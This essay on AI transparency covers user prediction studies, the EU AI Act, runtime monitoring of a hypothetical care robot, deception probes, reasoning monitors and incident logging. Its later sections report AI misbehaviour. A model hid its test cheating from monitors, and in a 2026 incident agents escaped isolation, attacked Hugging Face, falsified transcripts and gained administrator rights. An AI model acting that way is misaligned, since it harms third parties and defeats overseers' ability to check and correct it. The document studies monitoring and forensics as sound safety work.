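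Most of these studies measured whether operators made good decisions rather than whether they could predict the agent. Selkowitz and colleagues came closer to measuring prediction by questioning participants about the situation during the task. Participants answered better when they could see the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty.

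### Simple models and apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did give people a prediction test, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. The experiments predate today's chatbots and used linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, much as the care robot does. The researchers tested whether people do better with a model that is simpler or whose workings they can see.

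In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a model, and a fifth did not. For two of the four, the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for the other two it used eight features. Within each pair, only one group saw the model's coefficients. For each of twelve apartments, participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then estimated the price themselves. With one exception, the four groups with a model saw the same predictions, so differences between them had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

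The group that saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed its predictions best (p < 0.001). The group that saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, behind even the people who saw none. The researchers had not planned that second comparison, but they got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. Showing users how a model works can therefore make them less able to anticipate what it will do.

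Being able to predict the simple model did not lead people to use it better. They followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5), although on ordinary apartments they would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad price. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, it priced them far too high. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). The repeat experiment found the same. For the less unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, neither experiment found that showing the coefficients significantly changed how far people departed from the model's price.

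Seeing the coefficients probably made the model's mistakes harder to correct because it drew attention away from the apartment itself. Two later experiments suggest this. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw coefficients in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared.

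The participants were lay people paid a small flat fee, and professionals who use a model every day may learn to check for odd cases. But the result still matters for the care robot. A nurse who knows the formula could correctly predict that the robot will not call after a silent fall with a score of 0.67, but would have to think about the patient to notice that this is a mistake.

### Language models and agents

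A linear model gives the same output whenever it gets the same inputs. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so one question can produce several answers, some of which may differ only in wording. A sensible test therefore has users predict broader features of the response, such as whether it will be correct or whether the model will refuse, rather than its exact text.

People tend to predict what a system will do by generalising from what they have already seen it do, as they would with a person. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing how a model answered one question and then revising their view of how it would do on another. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give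 it, because its successes lead them to overestimate how well it will do on other questions.

Users also find it hard to judge whether an answer they have already received is correct. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed participants a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones make fewer errors on questions of this kind, but that alone doesn't help a user find the remaining errors.

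An agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, is harder to predict. If a user could predict each step with 95% accuracy, and the errors were independent, the chance of predicting twenty steps in a row correctly would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But few users need to predict every step. Someone who asks an agent to find a train ticket may not mind which websites it visits, but needs to know whether it will pay without asking. A test for agents should therefore focus on the limits that matter to the user and on cases close to them, like the silent falls near 0.70.

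### Tools that users stop noticing

A person who has learned to anticipate a tool often stops thinking about it, and some philosophers call that transparency too. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart contrast seeing into a system with seeing through it. Seeing into it, which they call reflective transparency, covers its algorithms and data, its material side (such as energy use and labour), and its effects on the user, such as what satellite navigation does to a driver's sense of direction. Seeing through it is *transparency-in-use*, which a tool has when its user acts through it without noticing it. The idea comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience, where a standard example is a skilled carpenter who attends to the nail rather than the hammer.

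Andrada and colleagues, following the philosopher Michael Wheeler, note that understanding how a device works and using it without noticing it can each occur without the other. Someone may understand exactly how a device works while it is broken and constantly in the way. Another device may work so smoothly that its user forgets it, though nobody outside the company can see how it works. Andrada and colleagues' example of the second case is Edgerank, the Facebook algorithm that selected which posts people saw. Users interacted with their friends and hardly noticed the algorithm, and they had few ways to find out how it selected posts or to change it.

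They recommend some of each. A driver in traffic needs a navigation system that does not intrude, but the same driver, planning the route at home, may want to know why it selects one road over another. They doubt that a tool can offer much of both at once, but it does not have to if the explanation is available when the driver has time for it.

There is some case for calling a tool transparent when its user no longer notices it, because fluent use requires anticipation. A driver who never knew when the next navigation instruction was coming could not keep their mind on the road. A user who has stopped noticing a tool has, in effect, correctly predicted its behavior many times.

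But it has passed them only for the situations that came up. A patient might live with the care robot for months and stop noticing it, yet never learn from the quiet nights that silent falls may not count. A patient who no longer notices the robot also has no occasion to find out. Transparency as defined at the outset requires that someone be able to find out or understand something about the system, but transparency-in-use can exist even if nobody is able to. It is a useful property, though perhaps "unobtrusiveness" would be a better name for it. Andrada and colleagues cite the observation that computer scientists often call a process transparent when they mean that the user can't see it. A company that calls its product transparent in that sense hasn't told users what the product will do.

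### Instructions for use under Article 13

The AI Act approaches anticipation through written instructions. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations or people who use a system under their own authority, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Each system must come with instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. Among other things, the instructions must cover:

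- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy that deployers can expect, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
- foreseeable circumstances in which use or misuse may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance
- the measures for human oversight, including those that help deployers interpret outputs
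- maintenance, including software updates.

If Article 13 applied to the care robot, the second and third items would matter most. A provider that knew silent falls score lower would have to tell the operator. The fourth item might also matter, because some patients cannot call out after a stroke, so all their falls are silent.

The instructions would describe the robot as the provider supplied it, with a threshold of 0.65. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions, so it matters whether they allowed the operator to change the threshold. If they did, they should have explained how a higher threshold affects the detection of silent falls. If they did not allow the change, the operator may have breached Article 26 by raising the threshold.

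Either way, the instructions go to the operator. Article 13 gives the patient, who is not a deployer, no right to a copy. It also doesn't require the provider to check, by a prediction test or otherwise, that readers have understood the instructions. Article 26 requires deployers of some high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. An operator could comply with a notice by the bed saying that a robot watches for falls and calls the nurses, but a patient who read it might well conclude that any fall would bring a nurse.

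## Watching the system's internal state while it runs

A patient who misreads the notice by the bed comes to less harm if a nurse or another program notices in time to help that the robot has missed a fall. Monitoring the robot's internal state while it runs serves this purpose. Unlike the ability to anticipate what the robot will do, this monitoring does not depend on what the patient believes.

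### States and trajectories

Three numbers describe the care robot's *state* at any moment: impact, stillness and cry for help. On the night of the fall they reached (0.8, 0.9, 0). The *state space* is the set of all states the system could be in. For this robot it is a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. The robot's state is a point in the cube that moves as the readings change, and its path over time is a *trajectory*. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a trajectory a "signal", which consists of a list of real numbers for each instant, where each number has a physical meaning such as speed or acceleration.

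The scoring rule divides the cube with a plane, and the robot calls a nurse only when the point is on or beyond it. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.70 moved the plane and shrank the calling region from about 22% of the cube's volume to about 14%. Real falls don't spread evenly through the cube, so these percentages are not shares of falls. If the software holds the impact reading while it measures stillness, the point might have moved from (0.8, 0, 0), a score of 0.40, through (0.8, 0.5, 0), a score of 0.55, to (0.8, 0.9, 0), a score of 0.67, which is close to the plane but below the 0.70 threshold.

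### From a requirement to a verdict

*Runtime verification* is the most exact form of runtime monitoring. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, contrasts it with model checking, which needs a precise model of a system to examine every possible run in advance. Runtime verification examines only the run taking place, so it also works on a system that nobody can model.

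The first step is to write the requirement in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. Suppose the hospital wants this rule: after an impact of 0.7 or more, the robot must call a nurse or get an answer from the patient within 30 seconds. In signal temporal logic, a version designed for changing numerical readings, it becomes

□ (hit → ◇[0,30] (call ∨ answer))

The box means "always", the arrow "if … then", the diamond "at some point between 0 and 30 seconds from now", and ∨ "or". *Hit* is true at the moment the impact reading reaches 0.7 or more, *call* when the robot calls a nurse, and *answer* when the patient replies to the robot. *mstlo* (2026), which presents a software tool for this kind of monitoring, gives a rule of the same form: whenever a temperature exceeds 100 degrees, it must fall back below 90 within 5 minutes.

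A program then translates the formula into a monitor, a small machine that reads the states one by one. For this rule, the monitor needs three modes and a clock. It starts in a quiet mode. A hit without a call or an answer switches it to a waiting mode and sets the clock to zero, and a call or an answer returns it to the quiet mode. If the clock reaches 30 before either happens, the monitor moves to a violated mode and stays there.

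Finally, the monitor receives the states as they occur and returns a verdict after each one. Bauer and colleagues define three verdicts. The requirement is violated if no continuation could satisfy it, satisfied if every continuation would, and undecided otherwise. For a single fall, the verdicts are as follows.

| Seconds after the impact | Verdict that night | Verdict if the patient had answered at second 12 |
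|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 10 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 12 | Undecided | Satisfied |
| 29 | Undecided | Satisfied |
| 30 | Violated | Satisfied |

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that a verdict of satisfied or violated is final, whatever the system does next. A call at second 31 would help the patient but would not undo the violation. The full rule, with its "always", cannot be judged satisfied while the robot is in service, because the robot might break it at the next fall, so it stays undecided until the first violation.

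A monitor can check this rule because it has a deadline. If the rule required only that a nurse *eventually* come after every hard fall, the monitor could never reach a verdict. The nurse might still come however long the patient has waited, and a visit after one fall doesn't show that a nurse will come after the next. Bollig calls a requirement *monitorable* if a definite verdict always remains possible, whatever the monitor has observed so far.

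One clock is enough even if the patient falls twice within 30 seconds, because a single call covers both falls and the earlier deadline comes first. Other medical rules are harder to monitor. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) describes rules for ward robots that set a minimum and maximum delay between a patient taking a drug and its effect appearing. An effect might come at the right time for one dose but too early for the next, so the monitor has to track each dose separately. It also cannot report an effect as missing until the maximum delay has passed.

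Monitors are usually small, which matters because they run alongside the system and should not slow it down. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors from a standard collection of specifications and found that almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

### A violation without a malfunction

At second 30 the monitor reports a violation, although the scoring rule worked as designed. The hospital's two rules conflict. With a stillness reading of 0.9 and no cry, any impact from 0.70 up to 0.86 starts the 30-second clock without producing a call, so only an answer from the patient can prevent a violation. This robot is so simple that an engineer could have found the conflict before installing the robot.

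The verdict does not include a reason. The monitor received a hit followed by 30 seconds with no call and no answer, which is also what it would have received if the robot's transmitter had broken. Bollig treats the search for a hidden fault as a separate problem, called diagnosis, and shows that it has no solution when a faulty run and a normal run look the same to the observer. It would help if the monitor also received the score. A score of 0.75 with no call would point to a fault, while 0.67 with no call is what the formula prescribes. But no reading from the robot could reveal that the operator had raised the threshold to save money.

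Monitors also miss events their rules don't cover. One of the falls used earlier to test the patient's predictions was a slide from the bed with a shout, with an impact of 0.5, and the 30-second rule ignores it. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would cover that fall but would also start the clock for more harmless bumps, and the operator had raised the threshold because of false alarms. False alarms would disturb nurses less under this rule, since a patient can stop the clock by answering the robot.

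An operator that can raise a threshold can presumably also change 30 seconds to 300. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* describes a design in which clinicians write the rules and a separate computer translates them into temporal logic. The robot receives the rules at the start of a session and can't alter them. An operator that wanted to change a rule to save money would then have to persuade the clinicians.

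A verdict of satisfied or violated also does not show near misses. The *mstlo* tool can instead compute robustness, a number that measures how far a signal is from meeting or breaking a requirement. That night's robustness is −0.03 for the requirement that the score reach 0.70. If the nurses' screen had flagged every value from −0.05 up to 0, someone could have seen the fall well before second 30. Those values correspond to scores from 0.65 to 0.70, so flagging them would in effect have restored the old threshold.

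### What onlookers understand from a live display

People who watch a system's internal states may notice a problem that no rule covers, if they can understand the display. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, then at the University of Bath, built their definition of transparency around this possibility. Their paper *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (2016) defined transparency as an "always-on mechanism" that can report a system's behaviour, reliability, senses and goals. A longer version, *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (2017), changed "always-on" to "always-available". The change fits their further condition that users should be able to request this information in a form they can understand.

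Theodorou and colleagues arrived at the definition after finding others too narrow. As worded, the British robotics principle that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent" could be met with technical documentation on a website, which the user would have to find and understand. Other researchers had built robots that alert the user when they detect something abnormal in their own behaviour, but Theodorou and colleagues objected that a robot may not detect its own misbehaviour. The care robot is an example, because nothing that happened that night was abnormal under its own rule.

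The definition centres on exposing decision-making in real time, but it also covers reports on capabilities and reliability, which help users anticipate a system's behaviour. The Bath researchers' display tool, ABOD3, draws a robot's plan as a tree. Each element flashes when the robot uses it, glows more brightly with repeated use, and then fades. Users can hide branches, which is necessary because a robot of this kind may use elements of its plan thousands of times a minute.

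The robot in the experiments, called R5, was a cheap tracked machine that searched an enclosed area for people. It had six "drives", or possible goals, in order of priority: sleep to save the battery, protect the motors, look ahead while moving, detect a human, avoid an obstacle, and roam. A higher-priority drive could interrupt a lower-priority one. The robot sent a record of each step over WiFi, and the display highlighted the active drives.

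Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether people who had not been briefed about the robot understood it better with the display. In the first experiment, 22 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and 23 watched the same video with the display added. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person for at least three minutes, and 27 of them could also see the display on a large monitor. Afterwards, participants described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person with it was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which group the participant was in.

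| | Video, no display | Video, display | Live robot, no display | Live robot, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Reported understanding the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Believed the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The difference in accuracy was significant in both experiments (p = 0.0065 for the video, p = 0.0013 for the live robot). People's confidence that they understood the objective rose significantly only with the live robot. Their belief that the robot was thinking rose only with the video, and that increase was barely significant (p = 0.050). The display had no significant effect on how intelligent they thought the robot was.

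These effects are large for a display that came with no explanation, but the observers still understood the robot poorly. The video score had a maximum of 6, so people with the display earned little more than half the points. The second experiment counted a fourth question, which should have raised the maximum to 8, but the paper still gives it as 6. Some participants with degrees in science or engineering thought the robot was mapping the room or looking for certain colours, and one wondered whether it was about to throw something into a bucket. In the video, the display highlighted "Sleep" whenever the robot stood still with its lights off, but only one viewer who saw the display gave sleep as the reason it stopped. The researchers concluded that this question had been ambiguous and left it out of the scores.

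Later experiments had the same limit, and Wortham reports in his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, that no version of the display or the robot brought observers' accuracy above 59%. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its decisions aloud instead of displaying them, and understanding improved by a comparable amount. But according to Wortham's thesis, a talking robot also made people who saw it on video much more confident that they understood it, and he suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones.

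A phone version superimposed the plan on the camera's view of the robot. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues tested it with 45 people in *Improving Robot Transparency* (2019), and those who had the app rated the robot as livelier and friendlier. Twenty people in each group answered a question about whether they would trust such a robot at home, and 17 with the app said they would, compared with 11 without it. Rotsidis and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.038), but the usual correction for small samples raises p to about 0.08. They suggest that the app may have reassured people by showing them that the robot had no recording equipment. That seems doubtful, because they quote one app user who thought the robot was "occasionally taking pictures".

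Nobody in these experiments had to catch a mistake as it happened. It is also easier to describe a robot's purpose after watching it for a few minutes than to notice, during a night shift, that a score has stopped at 0.67. A live display on a ward carries a further risk because it has to make sensor data retrievable. Theodorou and colleagues warn that hackers could target such data and that companies or governments could misuse it for profiling.

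### Neural networks and probes

ABOD3 works because R5's developers gave the parts of its plan names such as "Sleep" and "Detect Human". The internal state of a neural network consists of *activations*, the numbers that its units produce while it processes an input, and nobody has named them. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from 2024, has 80 layers that each pass on 8,192 numbers for every word fragment, or 655,360 in all. Its state space therefore has hundreds of thousands of dimensions instead of three, with no labels such as "impact".

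This does not rule out runtime verification. The 30-second rule refers only to a sensor reading, a call and an answer, so the same monitor would work unchanged on the rival manufacturer's neural network. A rule about what happens inside the network is harder to check. For example, a rule might require that the network never register a silent fall and still give it a low score. The formula would need a variable for "registers a silent fall", and no single activation provides one.

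Researchers try to construct such variables with *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. To build one, the rival's engineers would run the network on recordings that they had labelled as silent falls or harmless bumps, save the activations h from one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

probability of a silent fall = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

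comes out high for the falls and low for the bumps. They could then run the probe alongside the network in the patient's room. If the probe gave a high probability while the network's output stayed low, the information about the fall had reached that layer without leading to a call, and a nurse could check on the patient.

A probe finds only the property its developers labelled, and it may fail on cases unlike its training examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. This formula also assumes that the information lies along a single direction, which is not always true. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a counterexample from a language model deciding where to break a line of text. The model tracked the number of characters in the line, and its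 activations represented that number as a position along a curve through several dimensions.

Probes have also detected more abstract properties. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

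Such a probe is less useful when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one answer in a thousand is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but would also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. Whoever paid to check those alarms would have the same reason to raise the threshold as the care robot's operator had.

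### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. This text is easier to monitor than activations because it is already in words, and a second model can read it while the first works. A reader might find an agent's plan to do something forbidden during a long task before the agent takes the first step.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared reading a model's reasoning with watching only its actions. During training, a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. When the researchers then penalised the model in training for writing about cheating, it eventually stopped mentioning its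 intention but kept cheating. How well reading the reasoning works therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, as well as on whether the text reflects what determined the output.

A later OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), uses *monitorability* to mean how well a monitor can predict properties of a system's behaviour from what it observes. It found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitorability in this sense is a matter of degree, whereas in Bollig's sense a requirement is either monitorable or not. The 30-second monitor's report of a violation is also final, while someone reading an agent's reasoning may suspect cheating at the third step and find an innocent explanation at the fifth. If the reader finds nothing suspicious, the agent may have behaved well, or it may not have written down what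 mattered.

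## Reconstructing events from records

If nobody notices the missed fall in time, the hospital and the family have to work out afterwards what happened. Forensic transparency is the ability to do this from records made at the time. It is separate from runtime monitoring. The 30-second monitor needs only its current mode and a clock, so it could report a violation without keeping anything that would help explain it.

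### Two meanings of "black box"

Writers on AI use "black box" in two nearly opposite senses, sometimes in the same chapter. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) uses it for a system so complex that a complete and accurate explanation of its decisions may be impossible, and a little later for a device that records what a robot does. The second sense comes from aviation. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) traces the phrase to the Royal Air Force in the late 1940s, where it was slang for navigational instruments. It later came to mean any apparatus in a sealed container, and from the mid-1960s it usually meant the flight data recorder.

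A system can be a black box in both senses. If the rival manufacturer fitted its neural network with a recorder that stored every reading and output, an investigator would learn that the network gave a silent fall a low score, but not what in the readings led to that score. The care robot could have the opposite problem. Anyone can understand its formula, but without records nobody could establish the next morning whether the impact reading had been 0.80 or 0.86, and so whether the robot should have called.

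### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical not to have one. The 2022 paper by Winfield and colleagues turned the idea into a draft standard for social robots, which are designed to interact with people. The recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, the positions the motors actually reached, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Every record has a date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

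A record should include decisions because the same inputs and outputs can have several explanations. Suppose a robot detects an obstacle on its right and turns left. It may have been avoiding the obstacle, or its route may have turned left there anyway. The draft's sample record shows which by including a decision code and the words "obstacle detected". Charisi and colleagues argue similarly for robots with an "ethical governor", software that checks possible actions against ethical rules. They expect a record of the governor's successive states to show an investigator exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible for written rules, but less so for a neural network's unnamed activations.

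An investigator could sometimes rerun the software instead of relying on recorded internal states. For the care robot, the three readings and a copy of version 2.3 are enough to recompute the score. This works only if the record of inputs is complete, the operator has kept the old version, and the software gives the same result each time, which a language model may not do. Storing every internal state of a large model is impractical, so somebody has to choose which ones to keep. At two bytes each, the activations of Llama 3.3 70B take up 1.3 megabytes for each word fragment, or 1.3 terabytes for a text of a million fragments.

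The draft standard leaves that choice to the manufacturer. In the records of the robot's operation, the decision, its reason and all the sensor readings are optional. A record containing only its length, the time and a checksum would conform. The standard has no field for a score or a threshold, so the care robot's manufacturer would have to put them in the text that gives the reason, or in a field reserved for the manufacturer's own use. The robot's version is also optional, and it goes in a single separate record that describes the whole robot. If an update overwrites that record, the record no longer shows which version was running on the night of the fall.

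### How often and how far back

The draft suggests storing motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. If the impact of a fall produces a spike lasting a fifth of a second, a recorder that takes one instantaneous reading every two seconds has a one-in-ten chance of catching it. The draft already allows extra records for irregular events such as a user's command, and a sudden impact could also trigger one.

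Once the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest records, so the kind of data it stores determines how far back the records go. In the draft's example, a camera image takes up 307,200 bytes. Storing one every ten seconds uses about 2.7 gigabytes a day, whereas storing a 200-byte sensor record every two seconds uses less than 9 megabytes. Without the images, the same memory would cover a period about 300 times as long.

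Recorders in aircraft and cars reflect different choices. The figures for the first two entries in the table come from the draft standard and *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020).

| Recorder | What it stores | How far back it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | More than 1,000 measurements on a modern aircraft, including autopilot settings | 17 to 25 hours |
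| Event data recorder in a car | The car's movements and the driver's actions around a crash | As little as 30 seconds |
| Data storage under UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control between car and driver, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures | Depends on capacity and national law |
| Ethical black box (2022 draft) | Sensor readings, motor positions and decisions, all optional | Until the memory is full |

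UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate a car without the driver's input. It requires a "data storage system for automated driving", which need not keep a continuous stream of measurements. The storage system records when the driver switched the automation on or off, when the automation signalled the driver to take over and why, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre, each with a time accurate to about a second. These records are enough to establish whether the car or the driver was in control at the moment of a crash, but they may not explain why the car braked, because the regulation doesn't require the system to keep camera images. The regulation is stricter than the draft for robots in requiring that an investigator be able to identify the software version present at each event.

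Thirty seconds can be enough for a car because a crash is unmistakable and marks what the recorder should save. The care robot had no such signal because its own rule did not require it to act. If a recorder saved its memory only when the robot called a nurse, it would lose every fall the robot missed. Saving the memory whenever the 30-second monitor reported a violation would have preserved the record of this fall.

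### Three logs of the same fall

Suppose the robot has one of three logs. The first has a single entry for the night, "no call". The second adds the readings of 0.8, 0.9 and 0. The third adds the score of 0.67, the threshold of 0.70 and the version, 2.3. If the entries are true, an investigator can draw the following conclusions about why no nurse came.

| Possible cause | "No call" only | With readings | With score, threshold and version |
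|---|---|---|---|
| The robot called, but nobody responded | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The impact and stillness sensors missed the fall | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The microphone missed a cry | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The software miscalculated the score | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| The score was high enough, but the robot failed to send the call | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
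| The score correctly fell short of the threshold | Possible | Possible | Confirmed |

The second log can mislead an investigator. Using the readings and the manufacturer's original manual, they would calculate a score of 0.67, find a threshold of 0.65 in the manual, and conclude that the robot had malfunctioned. They might then spend weeks looking for a fault in a working transmitter. Recording the threshold in force that night would have prevented this mistake.

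Even the third log doesn't show whether the microphone was working, because a silent patient and a broken microphone both give a reading of 0. The patient can settle that by confirming that they made no sound. The log also can't show whether the impact sensor was accurate, which matters because a slightly higher reading would have brought a nurse. The reason for the threshold is in the operator's change history, which an event log does not replace.

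Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis to infer causes from such facts. For each pair of events, investigators ask whether the second would still have happened without the first. For the care robot, both the higher threshold and the patient's silence count as causes, because the robot would have called if either had been absent. The test cannot be used to decide which of the two deserves the blame.

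Their own invented example is also a robot that fails to report a fall. A woman called Rose slips from a chair in her kitchen, and a neighbour finds her on the floor. The recorder holds data from the previous 24 hours. It shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her home, that its own sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. It has no entry for the fall, which indicates that the robot never detected it. But the probable reason for the bad data would have been hard to find in any log. It comes from an interview with the cleaner, who had wiped the robot with disinfectant, as the housing complex required.

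### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and support the provider's monitoring after the sale and the deployer's monitoring during use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

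If Article 12 applied to the care robot, its provider could hardly defend a log that recorded only "no call", since nobody could identify a risk from it. It is less clear whether the log would need the score and the threshold, but including the threshold would at least reveal the operator's change.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same, as far as the logs are under their control. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If a recorder overwrites its data every 24 hours, the data would therefore have to be copied elsewhere. At the rates in the draft for robots, six months of sensor records would take up about 1.6 gigabytes, and six months of camera images almost 490 gigabytes. If a family first asks for the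 records in the seventh month, the operator may already have lawfully deleted them.

Standards bodies are working out the technical details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Voting on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. By early June it had reached the final-draft stage, while a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at public enquiry, an earlier stage. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, stressed that both serve Article 12 but neither was final. ISO's catalogue later listed the international standard as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left.

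Europe may take longer to adopt the standard, since iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave a planned publication date of 14 June 2027. European adoption matters to companies because, under the Act, a system is presumed to meet a requirement if it follows a harmonised European standard that covers that requirement, once the Commission has published the standard's reference.

### The records of the Hugging Face incident

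An incident in July 2026 tested how much investigators can learn from extensive records. OpenAI was running AI agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

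The investigators had two main collections of records. One was a copy of the agents' message board, whose 1.2 million entries amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Most were very long, often millions of word fragments. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

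They had two records of the same events, so they could use one to test the other. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see only a little over 90% of that activity.

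These records showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The agents seemed to want information about how the test's automatic scorer worked more than they wanted the answers. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task, but the investigators' understanding is that OpenAI had not set up such a check. Investigators probably could not have discovered this mistaken belief from a log of actions alone. The incident is therefore good evidence for recording internal states as well as behaviour, even though written reasoning is an imperfect record of them.

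The same belief gave the agents a motive to falsify the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found entries that showed a different command from the one that had run. All of these were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could have missed more skilful falsifications. Agents also tried to delete messages from the board, apparently without success. However, by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board, and OpenAI did not make its copy until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents probably did not alter the board in any important way, but cannot rule it out. The risk of tampering is a practical reason to make data flow one way, as in the ethical black box, and to send copies promptly to a place the system cannot reach.

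There were too many transcripts for the investigators to read more than a fraction of them, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and no one noticed for some time. The investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

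The agreed scope also excluded other questions, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, how far the intrusion had reached, how well the safeguards had worked, and what had happened after 13 July. The investigators could not question the research model or run it again either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR's proposal for a full investigation includes tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. Such tracing would require design traceability, which transcripts of the incident cannot provide.

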